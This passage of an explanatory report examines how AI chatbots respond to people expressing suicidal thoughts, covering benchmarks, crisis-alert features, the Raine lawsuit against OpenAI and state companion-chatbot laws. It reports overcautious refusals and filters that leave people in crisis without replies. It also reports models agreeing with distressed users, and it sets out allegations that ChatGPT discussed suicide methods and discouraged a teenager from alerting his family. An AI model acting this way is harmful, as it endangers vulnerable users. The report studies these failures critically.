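To select conversations for clinicians to review, an AI judge read each one four times. A conversation needed at least one flag from those four readings in the September half of the audit, and at least three in the December half. Clinicians then reviewed only the conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had missed, so the audit contains no clinical assessment of the model's replies in conversations the classifier had caught.

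Ash's model gave no crisis resources in three of the 80 missed conversations that clinicians confirmed. The published failure rate of 0.38% is based on all 800 conversations the AI judge flagged. Based on only the 80 confirmed conversations, the rate is 3.75%, which is still low but ten times higher.

The random check of 600 conversations is only weak evidence for the low rate because it included just six people at risk. All six received crisis resources, but the true failure rate among such people could be anywhere from zero to about 46%.

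The audit also counted a conversation as a success if Ash gave crisis resources, so a referral with no other help would have passed. By a different standard, one of the three failures might have been among Ash's better conversations. Ash helped someone through an urge to self-harm without mentioning a helpline, and the user wrote afterwards that "the urge went away". Ash had given this person crisis resources a week earlier and did so again three days later.

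### Distress that comes out gradually

A person who wants to die may mention poor sleep, missed meals and cancelled plans during an hour of asking a chatbot for help with other things. The study by Peart and colleagues in November 2026 is the best test of whether models detect such signs. Three experienced community mental health support workers helped write nine scenarios about depression, psychosis and domestic abuse. They decided in which scenarios the chatbot should gently mention support while finishing the task, and in which it should stop the task and talk about the person's safety.

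The researchers ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models.

| Models | Met the standard, all remarks in one message | Met the standard, remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4, Llama 4 Maverick | 26–59% | 3–6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 | 68–97% | 59–87% |

Both versions contained the same remarks, so the difference comes from how the person revealed them. The two Claude models' results show that a chatbot can connect remarks made far apart, although even Opus 5 fell short in 13% of the conversations where they were spread out.

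No single remark was meant to amount to a crisis, and only some of the scenarios were about depression. The low scores suggest that GPT-5.5 would often miss the risk before a person said they were suicidal, when a simple question might lead them to say so. They don't mean that it would ignore someone who had already said so.

Models also struggle with indirect wording in tests about suicide. Peart and colleagues cite one test in which DeepSeek-R1 responded appropriately to 96.1% of explicit expressions of suicidal thoughts but only 51.9% of implicit ones. In another, which used hints that depend on cultural knowledge, GPT-4o referred to the suicide risk in 8.3% of its replies and GPT-5 in 41.7%. Newer models may do even better, but Message A, from the person who wishes not to wake up, is probably still more likely than Message B to get a poor reply.

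A model's judgment can also get worse over a long conversation. DistressBench comes with 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which testers tried to get Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to respond unsafely. The model broke at least one safety rule in 18 of them, most often by agreeing with the user when it should have intervened. Because this is a small model under unusual pressure, the result doesn't show how often long conversations go wrong in general.

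### When people mention who they are

In *CompAIssionate Other*, Goel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a person's stated identity changes how models reply. They took 1,154 posts expressing suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 153 about loneliness or feeling unloved, and removed any that already mentioned an identity. They then added a sentence such as "I'm gay", "I'm Muslim", "I'm straight" or "I'm a teacher" to the start of each post, leaving its other text unchanged. Six models answered every version.

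The user's identity made little difference to whether models refused, recognised the suicide risk or gave crisis resources. However, several models were more likely to blame the user's distress on presumed identity-related hardship if the user said they were, for example, gay or Muslim than if they said they were straight or Christian. A gay man who wrote only about losing his job might therefore receive a warm reply about how hard it is to live with prejudice.

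Some of these guesses are understandable, because opening a message with "I'm gay" may suggest that it is relevant. But opening with "I'm straight" prompted fewer of them. A wrong guess could harm the person if they conclude that the chatbot hasn't understood them, although the study did not test how people react. The chatbot could avoid this by asking whether the two things are connected.

Four of the six models were small open ones, and a small OpenAI model did much of the scoring, so the results may not reflect how the leading chatbots behave. Checking only for refusals or helpline numbers would have revealed almost no problems with any of the six.

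### Where refusals and blocks remain

Refusal is no longer the main failure in the leading models. In DistressBench, they did not give blanket refusals even when the person stated an intention to cause harm.

Some small models that businesses can run cheaply still refuse often, as Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B did in *Risk and Refusal*. Refusal would be one of the first things to fix in an app built on either model.

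Blocks are harder to count because most tests bypass the finished app and its filters. DistressBench found apparent blocks by accident when Claude Fable 5 returned an empty reply in 162 of 2,154 attempts (7.5%). A filter probably caused them, since most of the affected conversations got empty replies in all three runs, and the empty replies arrived much faster than real answers. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to Anthropic or to the service they used to reach the model, and people using Claude's own app may not encounter it. The true rate may also be somewhat lower, because one empty reply made the next more likely.

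The filter would have left some people in a crisis without a response. It left 34.2% of attempts to get a reply unanswered in conversations where the person was becoming more agitated, but only 0.8% in those specifically about suicidal thoughts or suicide planning. The team concludes that the filter reacted to hostile language and not to danger, but it may have been reacting partly to plans to hurt other people. Across all kinds of distress, it left 17.8% of attempts unanswered when the person was planning some kind of harm, compared with 2.4% when they were only thinking about it.

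A refusal-based test would have counted each empty reply as safe. DistressBench scored them as zero, which also changed how two versions of the model compared. Fable 5.1 returned empty replies only 1.7% of the time and scored 71.6% overall, ahead of Fable 5 at 69.4%. On the conversations that both versions answered, Fable 5 scored higher, at 74.9% to 72.6%.

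## Crisis lines, trusted contacts, human review and the law

Instead of blocking a message flagged for self-harm, a company can show the user a helpline, alert someone they know, or have trained staff read the conversation. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Character.AI all show a helpline, and OpenAI has gone furthest in alerting other people. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in 2025, are suing OpenAI over hundreds of self-harm flags that they say led to no help for their son.

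### What a flag leads to

Most of ChatGPT's responses are automatic. The app shows local crisis resources, and OpenAI may move the conversation to another model, but nobody else learns about it.

Trusted Contact, which OpenAI began rolling out in May 2026, lets an adult user name one other adult in the settings, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring software later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, encourages the user to get in touch first and suggests ways to begin. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the notice. According to OpenAI, the notice gives only the general reason and a link to advice on difficult conversations, without any of the chat. Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk* quotes the notice as saying that the user "may be going through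 a difficult time" and reports that it asks the contact to check in.

The user therefore learns of a possible notice to the friend before any reviewer has made a decision. This is honest and gives the user a chance to tell the friend themselves. It could also make them stop writing, and OpenAI's announcement includes no data on how people react.

A bigger weakness is that the user has to name a trusted contact before the crisis. Many people confide in a chatbot because they are afraid of burdening the people close to them, and they may be the least willing to name one of those people.

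Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can get alerts about signs of acute distress. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. But the following month its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would contact the authorities about a user under 18 if harm was imminent and it couldn't reach the parents.

The table also includes three other products, using information from their companies' announcements. Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, stopped offering open-ended chats to under-18s in November 2025.

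| Product | Trigger | Who decides | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, any user | A request for self-harm instructions, or signs of distress | Software | Local crisis resources appear |
| ChatGPT, linked teenager | Signs of acute distress | Software, then reviewers | A parent gets an alert |
| ChatGPT, adult with a Trusted Contact | Talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern | Software, then reviewers | The user gets a warning, and the contact may get a short notice |
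| Claude.ai | Suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including in fiction | Software | A banner offers helplines for the user's country |
| Gemini | Signs of a suicide or self-harm crisis | Software | A "Help is available" panel offers a crisis line and remains available during the chat |
| Character.AI | Words about suicide or self-harm | Software | A pop-up directs the user to a crisis line |

The sender of Message B has decided to act tonight. Every one of these products relies on that person to seek help, unless they are a teenager with a linked account or an adult who has named a contact. Even in those cases, human review may take most of an hour.

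### What the Raine family alleges

Adam Raine began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco that August. The *First Amended Complaint*, filed by their law firm, Edelson PC, sets out their allegations at length. No court has yet ruled on whether those allegations are true.

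According to the complaint, Adam told ChatGPT in late 2024 that he felt lonely and that life was meaningless, and later that he was thinking about suicide. By March 2025 he was using it for nearly four hours a day. The family alleges that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about methods, discussed his preparations with him and offered to draft a suicide note.

They also allege that ChatGPT came between Adam and his family. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave something in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making their chat "the first place where someone actually sees you". If the quotation is accurate, Adam was looking for a way to let his family know, and the chatbot talked him out of it.

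The complaint describes how much OpenAI's systems had detected by then:

- Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times.
- The moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm. It scored 181 of them above 50% and 23 above 90%.
- Flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- The system recognised injuries in photographs that Adam uploaded in March and April.
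- It gave his last photograph, which showed what he had prepared, a self-harm score of 0%.

The family says OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT would refuse requests for song lyrics or the text of a copyrighted book.

A single flag in a general chatbot is usually a false alarm, but more than 20 a week from one account is much stronger evidence. According to the complaint, Adam's conversations eventually passed 650 messages a day. At the 0.1% false positive rate that Nelson and colleagues measured for OpenAI's endpoint on everyday messages, that volume would produce only about five false flags a week. A reviewer would have had months of messages to read. The whole history is worth reviewing because a system that judged only the latest upload would have missed the last photograph, which was the most urgent.

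The complaint also cites OpenAI's published tests of GPT-4o, the model Adam used. GPT-4o scored 100% on withholding self-harm instructions in single-prompt tests and 73.5% in longer conversations. Anthropic's older model showed a similar gap.

### The argument about refusals

Edelson PC traces the failure to changes in OpenAI's written rules. In 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse outright when someone asked about self-harm. In May 2024, OpenAI's first Model Spec required it to stay in the conversation instead. In February 2025, the firm says, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The complaint attributes this rise to the February change, but his use was already growing and his condition was getting worse,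 so the timing alone can't show that the change caused it.

The family wants the old boundary restored. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that, among other measures, they want ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when a user discusses methods of suicide or self-harm.

That rule would have cut off the replies that the complaint describes, and if the allegations are accurate, silence would have been better. But ending the conversation wouldn't have alerted Adam's parents, who learned about the chats only when they searched his devices after his death. The rule would also cut off the sender of Message C, who is in despair and asks how to kill themselves, when they most need a response to that despair.

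The instruction to stay in the conversation didn't require ChatGPT to discuss methods or to discourage Adam from showing his family that he was in danger. A filter on its replies could have blocked both while the conversation continued, and an alert could have reached a parent. Elsewhere in the complaint, the family's lawyers argue for something similar, saying a reasonable system would have suggested help, alerted the authorities and ended the discussion.

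### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

In a response filed in November 2025 and reported by Insurance Journal (2025), OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Its lawyers said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. They also said he had told the chatbot that his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, and that in his last weeks he had described asking people for help and being ignored.

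The company also argued that Adam had misused the product. In its filing, as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it cited "unauthorised use" and "unforeseeable use", among other things, and said its terms of use prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act.

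The company had written rules for exactly this kind of conversation, so its claim that this was "unforeseeable" is hard to accept. Its argument based on the terms of use treats a person in danger as a rule-breaker, much as Azure's advice to developers does.

The 100 referrals are a more serious defence, but they don't contradict the complaint. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and give dangerous information in another. OpenAI said in August 2025 that this could happen in long conversations. The referrals also support the case against relying on helpline numbers. If OpenAI's count is right, ChatGPT suggested help more than 100 times without getting Adam to someone who could keep him safe, and by his own account he had already tried to reach the people around him.

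The full transcripts would settle some of this. OpenAI said in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and that the company had given them to the court under seal. It added in December that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

Causation will be hard to prove or disprove. Adam's history doesn't excuse replies that made things worse, but a jury would have to decide what he would have done without them.

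On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the Raines' suit against OpenAI with 11 others for joint handling (Superior Court of California, *Order Re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the move and Matthew Raine opposed it. The order paused all 12 suits until a new judge took over. In July, that judge was starting to plan the litigation, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 suits (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). There were 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

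As of December 2026, the court has not ruled on the merits of the Raines' suit. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, it has not resolved whether OpenAI owed Adam a duty, or whether ChatGPT was defective or caused his death. The parties in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, an earlier case against Character.AI's maker, settled before the court resolved similar questions.

### What California and New York require

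California's Senate Bill 243, in force since 1 January 2026, covers "companion chatbots", meaning systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The law excludes bots used only for customer service or similar business purposes. ChatGPT, which remembers past conversations, plausibly fits the definition even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant.

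An operator must have a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content, and must publish the details on its website. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. From 1 July 2027, the operator must also report to the state each year how many of these referrals it issued and how it detects and responds to suicidal ideation. It must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

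New York's law took effect slightly earlier, in November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and to refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. The state's attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Washington and Oregon passed companion chatbot laws in 2026.

Krishnan and colleagues argue that laws like California's are turning the difference between passive distress and active planning into a compliance requirement. That reads a lot into the text, which requires evidence-based measurement but also requires the same crisis referral whether someone wishes not to wake up or has decided to act tonight. A company could meet both requirements by measuring severity very well and responding to everyone identically.

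The largest enforcement actions so far rely on other laws. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The suit moved to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). In October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Their main charge is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). The harms they cite include promoting suicide, assisting with it or failing to discourage it. None of the nine states is California or New York, so these suits can't test those two states' companion laws.

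### Whether a block with a hotline number would comply

Suppose a companion app blocks Message A, from the person who wishes not to wake up, and displays "We can't discuss this. Call or text 988." This probably satisfies the referral duty in both states, because the app has detected the message, produced no harmful content and named a crisis service. Neither law requires the chatbot to keep talking, ask about immediate danger or respond to what the person wrote.

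Blocking a message without giving a crisis line number probably wouldn't comply with the law. If an app displayed Azure's error as "something went wrong", a user expressing suicidal thoughts would have received no referral. The legal duty falls on the business that offers the chatbot to users, so a small developer could break the law by leaving a supplier's default filter on without adding a referral message.

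If a developer showed a helpline only when OpenAI's intent category was positive, the person who wrote Message A would not see it, even though passive ideation is a form of suicidal ideation.

The measurement duty may be the hardest to meet with a simple filter. Krishnan and colleagues' results show that a yes-or-no flag designed to find forbidden content doesn't measure suicidal ideation in any clinical sense. But the law doesn't define "evidence-based", and a company could argue that any classifier with published test results qualifies, so regulators or courts will have to decide.

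The California law could encourage blocking. A cautious lawyer might read "preventing the production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content" as a reason to stop the chatbot from mentioning suicide, though a good reply to Message B has to mention it. In the annual report, companies also count how many referrals they issued, not how many people used them, so a company that showed the same banner after every sad message would report a high number.

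### Whether people use the helplines they are shown

Most people who see a crisis line during a conversation probably don't contact it. None of the 53 people in Ajmani and colleagues' survey reported doing so. The best experiment on how to change this predates modern chatbots. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention Platform* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) studied users of the peer-support app Koko whose posts a classifier had flagged as signs of a crisis. Only 21.8% said they were very likely to use the crisis services the app offered. The most common reasons for not using them were that people just wanted to chat or that their thoughts were too intense.

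The researchers randomly assigned some users to a short automated exchange that asked what was stopping them from using a crisis service and responded to their answer. A few hours later, those users were 23% more likely to report having used one. Only 41.3% of participants answered the follow-up questions, and their use of crisis services was self-reported, so the true effect could be smaller. The 23% is also a relative increase from a low starting rate.

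Still, this is randomised evidence for asking people what makes calling a helpline difficult. A language model could do this better than Koko's fixed script, though current models rarely do it. An app that blocks the message and shows a number can't ask. That seems to me the strongest practical reason to offer the helpline within a conversation.

If chatbots got much better at connecting people at risk of suicide with helplines, the helplines would need more staff. According to the families' petition in the Superior Court of California, ChatGPT had 67.7 million weekly American users in August 2025. If OpenAI's 0.15% estimate applied to them, about 100,000 Americans a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If one in ten contacted 988, it would receive roughly 43,000 more contacts a month, in addition to the more than half a million it already gets. That increase of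 less than a tenth seems manageable if someone pays for it. Otherwise, people who finally decide to call could wait longer for an answer.

False alarms add less to crisis lines' workload than you might expect from their number, because someone who sees a banner by mistake has no reason to call. The workload would be much heavier if companies automatically connected flagged users to a counsellor.

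### What it costs to involve someone else

A helpline banner reveals nothing about the user, but human review lets a stranger read what may be the most private thing a person has ever written. Trusted Contact limits this exposure by leaving the chat out of the notice, though a friend still learns that self-harm came up. If the flag is wrong because the user was writing a novel, the result may be an awkward phone call. For a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, a correct alert could be worse than a mistaken one, because an angry or dismissive reaction can lead to more self-harm.

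Sending emergency services is riskier, and even trained counsellors who are talking to the person sometimes do it without agreement. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2016), in *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline*, examined 491 calls in which counsellors judged the danger to be imminent. The counsellors sent emergency services without the caller's collaboration in about a quarter of the calls, and in the rest they got the caller to help keep themselves safe. A chatbot company that called the police as soon as its filter flagged a message would lose the chance to get the person's help.

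Involuntary hospitalisation may also endanger some patients. *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025) examined psychiatric evaluations in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Some doctors were much readier than others to hospitalise people against their will, and which doctor a patient saw was largely a matter of chance, so the study could compare similar patients who were and weren't hospitalised. Among patients whom some doctors would hospitalise and others wouldn't, hospitalisation roughly doubled the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the next three months.

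The result comes from one county and doesn't apply to people whom nearly every doctor would hospitalise. It also concerns hospitalisation, while many welfare checks end without anyone being taken to hospital. But a classifier's flag is far weaker evidence than a doctor's evaluation, so most people flagged for a police visit would be uncertain cases at best. The 988 Lifeline's rule is to involve emergency services without consent only when danger is imminent and other options have failed, which makes sense for chatbots too. For Message B, a company should first try to get the person to call, then try anyone they have named.

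If people come to expect that disclosing suicidal thoughts brings the police, some will stop disclosing them. This harm would be the hardest to see, because the company's figures will look better as disclosures fall. Fear of forced hospitalisation already keeps many therapy clients quiet. OpenAI at least warns users before it notifies a contact. If a company explained its whole policy when someone first mentioned suicide, including whether it ever calls the police, some people would say less, though others who had assumed the worst might say more.
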